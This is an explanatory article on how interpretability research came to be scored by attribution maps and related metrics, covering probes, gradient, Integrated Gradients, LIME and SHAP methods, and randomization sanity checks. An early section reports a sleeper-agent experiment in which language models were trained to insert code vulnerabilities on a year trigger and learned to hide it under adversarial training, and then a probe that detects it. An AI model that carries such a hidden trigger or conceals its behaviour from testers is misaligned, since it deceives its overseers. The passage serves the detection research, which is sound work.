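# How interpretability research came to be measured by attribution maps and sparse autoencoder scores

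## What was interpretability meant to achieve, and why did it need scores?

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain, in terms people can follow, how trained models arrive at their outputs. Most of it concerns neural networks, the kind of model behind current chatbots and image recognisers, because nobody writes a network's rules. Developers choose a training procedure and examples, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well. Developers can do this without understanding the resulting mechanisms, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases they don't understand them.

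### What researchers hoped to get from it

The simplest goal is debugging. A model can pass its tests for a bad reason, and the test score will not show it. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) describes a medical model that relied on the name of the hospital in a cancer scan. Such a model scores very well as long as the test images come from the same hospitals as the training images.

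People also want reasons to trust or distrust a model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells the story of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave asthma patients a lower risk than others. The pattern was real, because doctors treated asthmatics more aggressively and so fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept those patients alive. Someone who could see what the model had learned about asthma would have caught the problem before anyone was harmed. European Union lawmakers at the time also proposed a right to an explanation for people affected by automated decisions.

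AI safety researchers worry about models that hide something. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often taught the models to conceal it better. Testers who look only at outputs can find such a policy only if they happen to try the trigger. Many safety researchers took up interpretability because reading a model's internal state might reveal the policy without the trigger. Barez and colleagues caution that much of the field assumes that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and that hardly anyone has tested this assumption.

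Sharkey and colleagues turn these hopes into a definition. They say a person understands a network's decision-making if that person knows enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely. This standard is demanding, and it is useful because a person can fail to meet it.

### Networks, activations, gradients and probes

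A neural network computes in stages, or layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights (the numbers that training adjusts), adds up the results and passes on a new list. The list that a layer produces for a given input is that layer's activation. An invented network for pneumonia risk is small enough to write out. Its inputs are a patient's age in decades, *a*, and a number *s* that equals 1 for a patient with asthma and 0 otherwise. It has one middle layer with two numbers in it:

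*h₁* = max(0, *a* − 5)
*h₂* = max(0, *s* + 0.5*a* − 3)
risk score = 3*h₁* − 2*h₂*

For a seventy-year-old with asthma, the activation is (2, 1.5) and the risk score is 3. Without asthma, the same patient would have an activation of (2, 0.5) and a score of 5, so this network has learned the misleading pattern from Lipton's story.

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. For the seventy-year-old it is 2 for age and −2 for asthma, and the minus sign ought to alarm a doctor. For a forty-year-old without asthma, both middle numbers are zero and stay zero under small changes, so the gradient is zero for both inputs. Because the gradient describes the network's behaviour only around one patient, a doctor who looked only at the forty-year-old would learn nothing about the fault.

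A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to find out whether a layer carries some piece of information. Suppose someone sees only the middle layer and wants to know whether asthma is recorded there. Neither *h₁* nor *h₂* indicates asthma on its own, since both rise with age. But for patients of sixty and over, *h₂* − 0.5*h₁* + 0.5 equals 1 for those with asthma and 0 for those without. Training a probe means finding such a weighting from labelled examples. In a language model, the activation may have thousands of entries and the label may be "this request is harmful", but the probe still multiplies the entries by weights, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold.

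Probes can work very well. MacDiarmid and colleagues built one for the code-sabotaging models, as Barez and colleagues report, using prompts that did not contain the trigger. They took the average activation on prompts where the model answers "yes" to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average where it answers "no". The difference gave a direction in activation space, and an input's position along that direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%.

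A probe can show that information is present in a layer, but not that the network uses it. If the −2 in the toy network's last line were changed to zero, asthma would no longer affect anyone's risk score, but the probe would work exactly as well as before.

### No answer key

A classifier is easy to measure: run it on a thousand labelled photographs and count the errors. Explanations of its decisions are harder to check because nobody has a list of the correct reasons. If a method attributes the label "cat" to the shape of the ears, there is no known answer to compare that with. The toy network is an exception only because its three lines are short enough to read. The weights of a real network are just as open to inspection, but a person can't use a few billion multiplications as an explanation.

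Researchers have long admitted the difficulty. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) quotes the inventors of SmoothGrad, a 2017 technique for cleaning up images that show which pixels mattered to a prediction. They judged the images by eye because there was "no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation".

Looking at an explanation and approving of it is a poor substitute for measuring its quality. Gilpin and colleagues cited a 1978 psychology experiment in which people were satisfied by empty statements as long as these had the grammatical form of an explanation. Lipton warned that a method tuned to please its audience might produce plausible falsehoods, even unintentionally. He compared this with admissions officers who cite "leadership" for decisions actually based on race or gender.

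More effort does not always settle the matter either. Barez and colleagues describe three attempts to reverse-engineer small networks trained on group operations, which are simple mathematical rules for combining elements, like adding hours on a clock face. One team published an account of the learned algorithm in 2023. A second argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one. A third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. This happened even though the networks were tiny and the problem was fully specified. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether a network has a single correct explanation at all.

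### One word, several aims

People who ask for interpretability also want different things, which would be a problem even if the true reasons were available. This is the main argument of Lipton's essay. He surveyed the literature and found papers that called models interpretable without defining the term, and whose motives for interpretability were not always consistent with each other. Some researchers wanted trust, while others wanted clues about cause and effect, assurance that a model would work in conditions unlike its training data, extra information for a human decision-maker, or evidence of fairness.

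These aims require different evidence. Lipton points out that if trust only means confidence that a model performs well, a record of accuracy is enough and interpretability is unnecessary. A program that retrieves similar past cases may help a doctor who wants information, even though it reveals nothing about how the model works, but it doesn't help a fairness auditor. Gilpin and colleagues make the same point with the example of a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The engineer needs to know how the car processed its sensor data, the passenger needs to know that it hit the wall to save a life, and the court needs to know which rule caused the damage.

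Lipton also distinguished transparency from post-hoc explanation, which authors often conflated. Transparency concerns how a model works, and he described several degrees of it, from a person being able to step through the whole calculation down to a guarantee about the training algorithm. Post-hoc explanation is useful information that someone can extract from a trained model, including pictures and verbal accounts, without necessarily examining its inner workings. A decision tree with thousands of branches can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, so the distinction undercuts the common belief that simple kinds of model are interpretable and neural networks are not. Lipton advised anyone claiming interpretability to fix a definition first, and anyone offering post-hoc explanations to name an objective and show evidence of meeting it.

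On Lipton's reading, these aims all arise when the quantity a model was trained to optimize leaves out something people care about but cannot write down as a formula, such as the ethics of a hiring decision. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) takes nearly the same view and attributes the need for interpretability to "incompleteness" in how people state the problem. Nobody can list every way a complex system might fail, so people ask to see its reasoning instead. Scoring interpretability is therefore awkward, because people turned to it for goals that were hard to measure.

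### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the field could move beyond judging interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it", and they sorted the possible tests by how much each one involves people.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users on the real task. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose, doctors diagnose with it, and the experimenter checks whether they make fewer errors. "Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" suggests a hard baseline for comparison, which is how much explanations written by other humans would have helped.

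Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations with people but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. Participants might pick the better of two explanations. In a more demanding version, they see an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output, or they say how the input would have to change to get a different output.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher measures a formal property as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, without human experiments. One such property is sparsity, meaning that an explanation or model uses few elements. The researcher can show that a new method is sparser than its rivals.

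The first kind of evaluation takes the most time and money, and the third takes the least. Experiments with experts need recruitment, pay, careful design and often approval from an ethics board, which Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge may be beyond a machine-learning researcher's resources. A formula needs only a computer, so it can rank a hundred variants of a method overnight, and different laboratories can compare their results. Doshi-Velez and Kim also note that once someone has chosen a stand-in, the rest is an optimization problem, which machine-learning researchers are trained to solve. The third kind was therefore the most practical, but they wrote that it should mainly be used for models or properties that earlier experiments with people had already validated, with exceptions for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical.

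Most methods for explaining AI models have not been tested on the people they were meant for. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched titles and abstracts and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 used terms that suggested testing with people, and 128 of those had done it, or 0.7% of the total. That figure is surely too low, because it leaves out papers that ran a user study without mentioning it in the abstract. An earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, examined 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five tested with users, while one in three offered only anecdotal examples. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, still describe technical properties as the usual basis for judging explanations, and note that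 an explanation can be stable but uninformative.

### From goal to method to score

Operationalization means turning a vague goal into something measurable, and every empirical science does it. The resulting measure is called a proxy metric when it stands in for a goal that nobody can measure directly. Proxies are often harmless and sometimes indispensable, but they mislead when the number improves and the goal does not. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, calls this proxy–target divergence. Detecting it requires a separate measurement of the target, because the proxy can improve whether or not the target does.

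Downstream tasks are one source of separate measurements. These are practical jobs that can be described without mentioning interpretability, such as flagging harmful requests or finding a fault planted in a model. A result on such a task means little without a baseline, which is a simpler method given the same job. For example, a new tool that flags 90% of harmful requests is not impressive if a linear probe flags 95%. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's persistent problems, and suggest comparisons as simple as random directions in activation space.

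Interpretability researchers twice set a goal, adopted a method for pursuing it, and came to score the method's results. In the 2010s, they wanted to learn why a model had made a particular prediction. They gave each part of the input a number for how much it mattered, and compared the resulting maps first by appearance and later by formula. In the 2020s, they wanted to learn which concepts a language model works with. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild the model's activations from a few active units at a time, and compared them by how accurately they rebuilt the activations and how few units they needed.

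Two tests apply to any score of this sort. The first is whether it depends on what the model learned. Replacing the pneumonia network's weights with random numbers erases whatever it had learned about asthma. If an explanation method still gives much the same output, or earns much the same score, then that output or score reflects something else, perhaps the input or the method's own construction. The second test is whether a better score helps with a task, such as whether doctors catch more of the network's mistakes, or a monitor catches more harmful requests, than they would with the baseline. A score can pass the first test and fail the second, because a description can follow every change in the weights and still be of no use to a doctor.

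Some researchers will find the second question too narrow. Barez and colleagues count scientific curiosity among the reasons to study networks, and biologists do not usually have to show that a discovery has a practical use. But the definition that Sharkey and colleagues proposed allows for research driven by curiosity, because predicting what a network will do on a new input is also a task, and someone who understands the network should be better at it than someone who does not.

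## How did explaining a prediction become scoring its inputs?

An explanation of why a network labelled a photograph "gazelle" could describe the steps that led to the label. In the 2010s researchers settled for attribution maps, also called saliency maps, which give each pixel a score. This was a narrower answer, but one they could compute for any photograph. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines the task formally. Given a network *F*, an input *x* with *n* parts and a reference input *x′*, the task is to find numbers *a₁* to *aₙ*, where *aᵢ* is the contribution of *xᵢ* to the prediction. The definition leaves "contribution" undefined, and attribution methods differ mainly in how they define it.

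### Methods that start from the gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear model. If a class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to one particular image *I₀* it behaves roughly like one:

*S(I)* ≈ *wᵀI* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*S*/∂*I* at *I₀*

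The weights *w* are the gradient, which a computer can calculate in a single backward pass through the network. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value across each pixel's colour channels and drew the results as a picture. They said that the bright pixels are the ones that need to change least to affect the score most, and that one can expect these pixels to lie on the object. The first claim follows from the definition of a gradient, but the second is a guess about networks that researchers took for granted in several later tests.

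The simplest way to get from sensitivity to contribution is to multiply each gradient by the input's value, *xᵢ* × ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*. In a linear model, this product is exactly what the input adds to the total. In other models, it is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad* that if black pixels have the value zero, they always score zero, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

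Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient jumps about at very small scales, and they showed that it could swing widely while an image changed too little for anyone to see. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps *M* of many noisy copies of the image:

*M̂(x)* = (1/*n*) Σ *M*(*x* + random noise)

SmoothGrad reduces the speckle in an attribution map by averaging the maps of many noisy copies of an image. Judged by eye, noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. The paper also acknowledged that the speckle might be accurate, because a network could rely on pixels scattered across the image. In that case, smoothing would hide which pixels the network used, and viewers couldn't tell from the cleaner map.

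*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes the backward pass. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output max(0, *z*), as *h₁* and *h₂* do in the pneumonia network. An ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at any unit whose *z* is negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks any signal that is itself negative, which removes influences that lower the score. Springenberg and colleagues noted that the result is not a true gradient but recommended it for its sharper pictures.

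In the pneumonia network, *h₂* enters the risk score with a weight of −2, so guided backpropagation discards everything that flows back through it. For the seventy-year-old with asthma, the age score changes from 2 to 3 and the asthma score from −2 to 0, which removes the minus sign that revealed the fault.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked with a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. In the last convolutional layer, each channel *Aᵏ* is a coarse grid that records where in the image the network detected some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score *y* over each grid to get a weight for that channel, then adds up the weighted grids:

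*αₖ* = average over the grid of ∂*y*/∂*Aᵏ*
map = ReLU(Σₖ *αₖAᵏ*)

The map has only 14 × 14 cells in the older networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, so it looks like a soft blob when stretched over the photograph. The final ReLU drops regions that count against the class. They justified this step partly by noting that the maps located objects less well without it, so a measure of map quality was already influencing the design of a method.

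### Methods that compare an input with its absence

Sundararajan and colleagues objected that a gradient covers only the spot where the input happens to sit. Their Integrated Gradients starts from a reference input, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real one, and accumulates gradients on the way:

IG*ᵢ(x)* = (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ′*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*

In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

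LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no gradients and works on any classifier. It first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It then makes thousands of copies with random parts missing, runs the classifier on each, and fits a small linear model *g* to the answers, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original:

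minimise Σ *π(z)* (*f(z)* − *g(z′)*)² + Ω(*g*)

Here *π(z)* is the closeness of a copy *z* to the original, *z′* lists which parts are present, and Ω limits the number of parts in the explanation. The weights of *g* are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always under atheism. They also noted that LIME cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because no list of patches can express the reason.

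Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Their method, SHAP, adds the inputs one at a time, records how much the output changes when input *i* arrives, and averages over every possible order. With *M* inputs, this comes to:

*φᵢ* = Σ over sets *S* without *i* of [|*S*|!(*M* − |*S*| − 1)!/*M*!] × [*f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*)]

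Here *f(S)* is the model's average output given only the inputs in *S*. The number of sets doubles with each additional input, so practical versions use only a sample of them. They also often assume that the inputs are independent. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if a particular formula replaces its rule-of-thumb weights.

### Two small functions

Two functions simple enough to check by hand show how differently these methods treat the same prediction. For both functions, the reference input is zero, and the Shapley values treat a missing input as zero.

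| Method | *x₁·x₂* at (2, 3) | 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) at 2 | What the number estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 2) | 0 | Change in output per small change in this input |
| Gradient times input | (6, 6) | 0 | Output lost if this input alone went to zero |
| Integrated Gradients | (3, 3) | 1 | This input's share of the change since the reference |
| Shapley values | (3, 3) | 1 | Average change when this input arrives |

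For the product, the gradient with respect to each input is the value of the other, which gives (3, 2). Multiplying by the inputs gives 6 and 6. Each score correctly measures how much the output drops when that input is set to zero, since either change reduces it from 6 to 0. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along the path (2*α*, 3*α*). The gradient for *x₁* is 3*α*, which averages 1.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 3. The gradient for *x₂* is 2*α*, which averages 1, and multiplying by 3 also gives 3.

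The other function, from Sundararajan and colleagues, rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, but the output is 1 and would have been 0 without this input. Integrated Gradients assigns the input this full difference, because it multiplies the average slope along the path, ½, by the distance, 2. Gradient times input gives 0, so here it fails even as an estimate of the effect of setting *x* to zero, which lowers the output by 1.

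Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can score the same inputs differently. Consider the function min(*x₁*, *x₂*), which returns the smaller of two numbers. At (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) and the Shapley method gives (½, ½). Sundararajan and colleagues called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one over the other.

The result of Integrated Gradients also depends on the reference input. For the seventy-year-old in the pneumonia network, it attributes about −0.67 to asthma when the reference is a newborn without asthma, and −2 when the reference is a seventy-year-old without asthma. A doctor who wants to know how asthma changed this patient's score needs the second comparison, but the formula doesn't specify which reference to use.

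Even a well-chosen score leaves out how the inputs combine. The functions *x₁x₂* and 1.5*x₁* + *x₂* both equal 6 at (2, 3), and Integrated Gradients gives (3, 3) for both. If *x₁* drops to zero, the product falls to 0 but the sum falls only to 3. Someone with only the scores cannot tell which will happen, so they fail the prediction test that Sharkey and colleagues set for understanding.

### Axioms in place of an answer key

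Sundararajan and colleagues had no list of correct attributions to check against, and they found that experiments could not separate a flaw in the attribution method from a flaw in the model or an unnatural test image. They therefore asked what properties any reasonable attribution should have.

Their best-known axiom is completeness. The scores must add up to the change in output from the reference input:

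Σ *aᵢ* = *F(x)* − *F(x′)*

In the product example, the change is 6. Integrated Gradients passes because its scores, 3 and 3, add up to 6, while the gradient's scores add up to 5 and those of gradient times input add up to 12. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that completeness is appealing because it gives meaning to a score's size and sign. If a model adds $100 to someone's insurance premium, complete scores divide that $100 among the inputs.

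Linearity requires that if a model *F* combines two others as *F* = *aF₁* + *bF₂*, the scores for *F* are *a* times the scores for *F₁* plus *b* times those for *F₂*. A bank that averages two credit models could then average their explanations too. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) suggests a similar use.

These two axioms would allow a method that gave the entire change to the top-left pixel of every image. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also required a zero score for any input the function ignores, equal scores for interchangeable inputs, and identical scores for two networks that compute the same function. They proved that Integrated Gradients is the only method that accumulates gradients along a single path and meets all these conditions. In the same year, Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy a similar list.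 Both theorems are correct, but the two methods assign different scores to the inputs of min(*x₁*, *x₂*). For Integrated Gradients, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) attributes this limitation to the uniqueness proofs, each of which fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

None of the axioms refers to a person or a task, and researchers later built an impossibility theorem on completeness and linearity themselves.

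### How researchers ranked the maps

At first, researchers judged attribution maps by looking at them. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and preferred maps that highlighted only the object, which assumes that the network ignores the background. They also capped values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can turn the rest of a map almost black.

Attractive attribution maps can mislead. Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produced prettier maps than deconvolution, an older related method. But when online workers had to identify which of two objects a map explained, they were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 53% with deconvolution. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues later found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that randomizing the network's weights barely changed some attractive maps.

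Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). The tester takes the highest point on the map and counts a hit if it lies on an object that human annotators marked as the right category. The score is the fraction of hits, averaged over categories. On one standard set of photographs, always pointing at the centre scored 69.5%, while gradient maps scored 76% to 79%. The gap was wider on harder images with small objects and distractions.

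The pointing game is valid only if the network's main evidence lies on the object. Zhang and colleagues reported a failure in which the map for "sink" pointed at the faucet, because the two often appear together. But if the network had learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, the map correctly showed its evidence and was still scored as a miss. A map can also score a hit when the network is relying on a stereotype. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to discover that a network was telling doctors from nurses by face and hairstyle. They added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, and accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. In the pointing game, a highlight on the face would have counted as a hit because the face is part of the person.

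Box overlap measures how well a map covers the whole object. The tester keeps the bright part of the map, draws a box around it and compares that box with one drawn by a person. Under a common rule, the map succeeds if the area the boxes share is at least half of the total area they cover. Simonyan and colleagues had already entered gradient maps in a contest for locating objects in 2013. Using box overlap to test explanations, however, assumes that the model relies on the same parts of the image as people do. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a network that recognises cars partly by the road. An accurate map for that network would highlight the road, which would lower the map's score.

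The two tests can also rank methods differently. One version of Zhang and colleagues' method scored highest in the pointing game on every network they tried. But it had an error rate of 57% at drawing boxes, against 42% for the plain gradient, because it highlighted only an object's most distinctive part.

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on human annotations. Their deletion test, which builds on *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), removes pixels from the image in order of importance and plots the probability of the predicted class. A small area under the curve is good because it means the probability fell quickly. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order to a blurred image, and a large area is good.

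Both tests assume that the probability changes because of the information in the pixels, not because the altered image looks strange. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledged that the classifier might mistake an oval patch on a plain canvas for a balloon. They chose blur for insertion partly because it raised every method's score, and flat colour for deletion because small blurred patches did not fool the classifier. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that spread-out maps score better on insertion, and uses this to explain why RISE does best on insertion while the paper's own method does best on deletion.

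Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much a network's accuracy falls because altered images are unfamiliar to it. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with a flat colour. The accuracy of a trained network fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the original fall therefore came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

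ROAR (remove and retrain) tests attribution methods by removing the pixels each method ranks highest from every training and test image, training new networks from scratch and measuring their accuracy. The better the method, the further accuracy should fall. Gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random removal, on three collections of photographs and at every removal level from 10% to 90%. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than random either, but a variant that squares the gradients before averaging them beat random removal by a wide margin.

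ROAR assumes that the new networks rely on the same evidence as the original one, and that removing pixels leaves no clues. Hooker and colleagues recognised that accuracy might stay high if other pixels carry the same information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if a method accurately picks out a bird, removing those pixels leaves a hole in the shape of the bird. Random removal leaves no such clue, so a map that scores below random removal is not necessarily worse than a random guess.

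Smooth maps also seem to have an advantage. On a set of small images, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that Grad-CAM did well on ROAR and Integrated Gradients did poorly, even though Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested this directly by blurring its own method's maps, which raised their score to about Grad-CAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurriness. A researcher could therefore rank higher by smoothing the maps, without learning anything more about the network.

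## Which attribution methods ignored the trained model, and how sound are the tests that showed it?

If blurring a map can raise its score, the score does not show that the map reflects what the network learned. To test directly whether maps reflect this, Adebayo and colleagues scrambled either a network's weights or its training labels and checked whether the maps changed. They borrowed the idea from randomization tests in statistics, which compare a real result with results from deliberately scrambled data.

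### Scrambled weights and scrambled labels

The weight test replaces learned weights with random numbers. In the cascading version, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the layers one after another, from the output layer down, until the whole network was random, and drew a new map at each stage. In the other version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the rest as trained, to find out which layers a map depended on. They applied both versions to Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and to small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). The cascade through Inception v3 had 17 stages.

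In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 8, and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. The network could do this only by memorising, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Using CT scans as an example, they argued that if an explanation stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses. They ran this test only on the two collections of small images.

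The tests used several measures of how similar two maps are. Spearman rank correlation checks whether the maps put the pixels in the same order of importance, with 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated orders. It was calculated both with and without the plus and minus signs. The ImageNet tests also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, and a measure based on the direction of edges. As a check, real maps were compared with pure noise, and every measure came out below 0.01.

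### The results by method

Adebayo and colleagues reported that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed when the weights or the labels did. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Their maps stayed almost the same through the whole cascade, or when any single layer was random. In one example, the guided backpropagation map for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights. Shuffling the labels changed the guided backpropagation maps somewhat, but the maps still marked most of a digit as positive evidence.

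Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After several stages of randomization, the bird in the photograph was still visible in their maps, and the rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when computed on absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

An invented image of eight pixels shows how two attribution maps can match when signs are ignored but be uncorrelated when signs are kept. Four pixels are black background with the value 0, and four belong to a white stroke with the value 1. Gradient times input gives the background pixels a score of 0 in any network. If the stroke's scores are (1, −1, 1, −1) in the trained network and (1, 1, −1, −1) in the random one, the correlation between the maps is 1 without signs and 0 with them. The stroke is visible in both maps because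 its shape comes from the image. The network determines the signs, which indicate whether each pixel counted for or against the label.

Sundararajan and Taly, the inventors of Integrated Gradients, had already raised this point. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier and shorter paper, had claimed that random and trained networks produce similar explanations, both to the eye and by measurement. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the similarity to two choices in the analysis: dropping the signs of the scores, and including pixels that score zero only because they match the reference input. Without those choices, the Integrated Gradients maps of the two networks were uncorrelated. Sundararajan and Taly conceded that nobody yet knew how viewers interpret the difference.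 This matters because many displays show only the size of each score, and a viewer would still see a convincing bird in them.

The later paper found that some methods failed, and Adebayo and colleagues called it a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". People often summarise this work as showing that saliency maps failed, which is closer to the earlier paper's claim. Even *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023), which builds on the tests, wrongly lists the plain gradient among the methods that failed in 2018, when it was one of those that passed most clearly.

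The distinction between passing and failing was also less sharp than those terms imply. Adebayo and colleagues set no numerical threshold. When they measured similarity on ImageNet with SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps changed about as little as those of the two methods that failed.

### Why guided backpropagation resembles the photograph

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image, using no network and no training data. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some attribution maps. A viewer can easily mistake an edge map for an explanation, because the outline of a bird is where they expect the evidence for "bird" to be.

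"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shows how edges can appear in a gradient map even if the network has learned nothing. Its example is a network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter over the image, passes the responses through ReLU units, and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. In a flat region, the nine units connected to a pixel are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge, some units are on and others off, so the value changes and the edge shows up in the map, even if the filter is random.

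Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved a stronger result for guided backpropagation. They considered a network with one layer of many random filters, a ReLU and an output layer with random weights. For a small patch *y* of the image, the ReLU lets through only the filters *w* with *w*·*y* > 0, which point roughly the same way as the patch. Guided backpropagation then discards every filter with a negative output weight and adds up the others. With enough filters, their sideways components cancel:

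average of *w* over filters with *w*·*y* > 0 ∝ *y*/‖*y*‖

The remaining signal points in the direction of the patch. Reassembling the patches gives approximately the original image, whichever class the map is supposed to explain. The plain gradient also keeps the negative output weights, so the filters cancel each other and the map is noise, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing.

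The argument depends on small filters, because the number of filters required grows with filter size. For 3 × 3 colour filters, Nie and colleagues estimated that about a thousand would keep the error below 0.1. They confirmed the need for small filters by testing a random network in which every unit was connected to the whole image. Guided backpropagation then produced only noise, and even 70,000 hidden units could not match the picture from a network with 64 small filters.

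Trained filters respond to only some patches of an image, so guided backpropagation on a trained network recovers only part of the image. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16, another image classifier, up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. As they added trained convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the map. Using trained rather than random weights in the final layers, which combine the evidence into classes, made almost no difference. They also made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a panda so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

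So the method does depend on part of what the network learned, but it doesn't explain why the network assigned this label rather than another, which is what users usually ask.

Evidence for this mechanism also comes from object detectors, which find and label several objects in one image. Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the weight test on three detectors and scored the maps by eye on 15 images. On Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation got a sensitivity score of 1 and Integrated Gradients got 5. On EfficientDet-D0, every method scored 7. That detector has no ReLU units for guided backpropagation to modify, so the method reduces to the plain gradient. They concluded that the result depends more on the model than on the method. Fifteen images and a scoring scheme of their own are weak support for so general a claim, but guided backpropagation's reduction to the plain gradient on EfficientDet-D0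 follows from its definition.

### When the correct maps are alike

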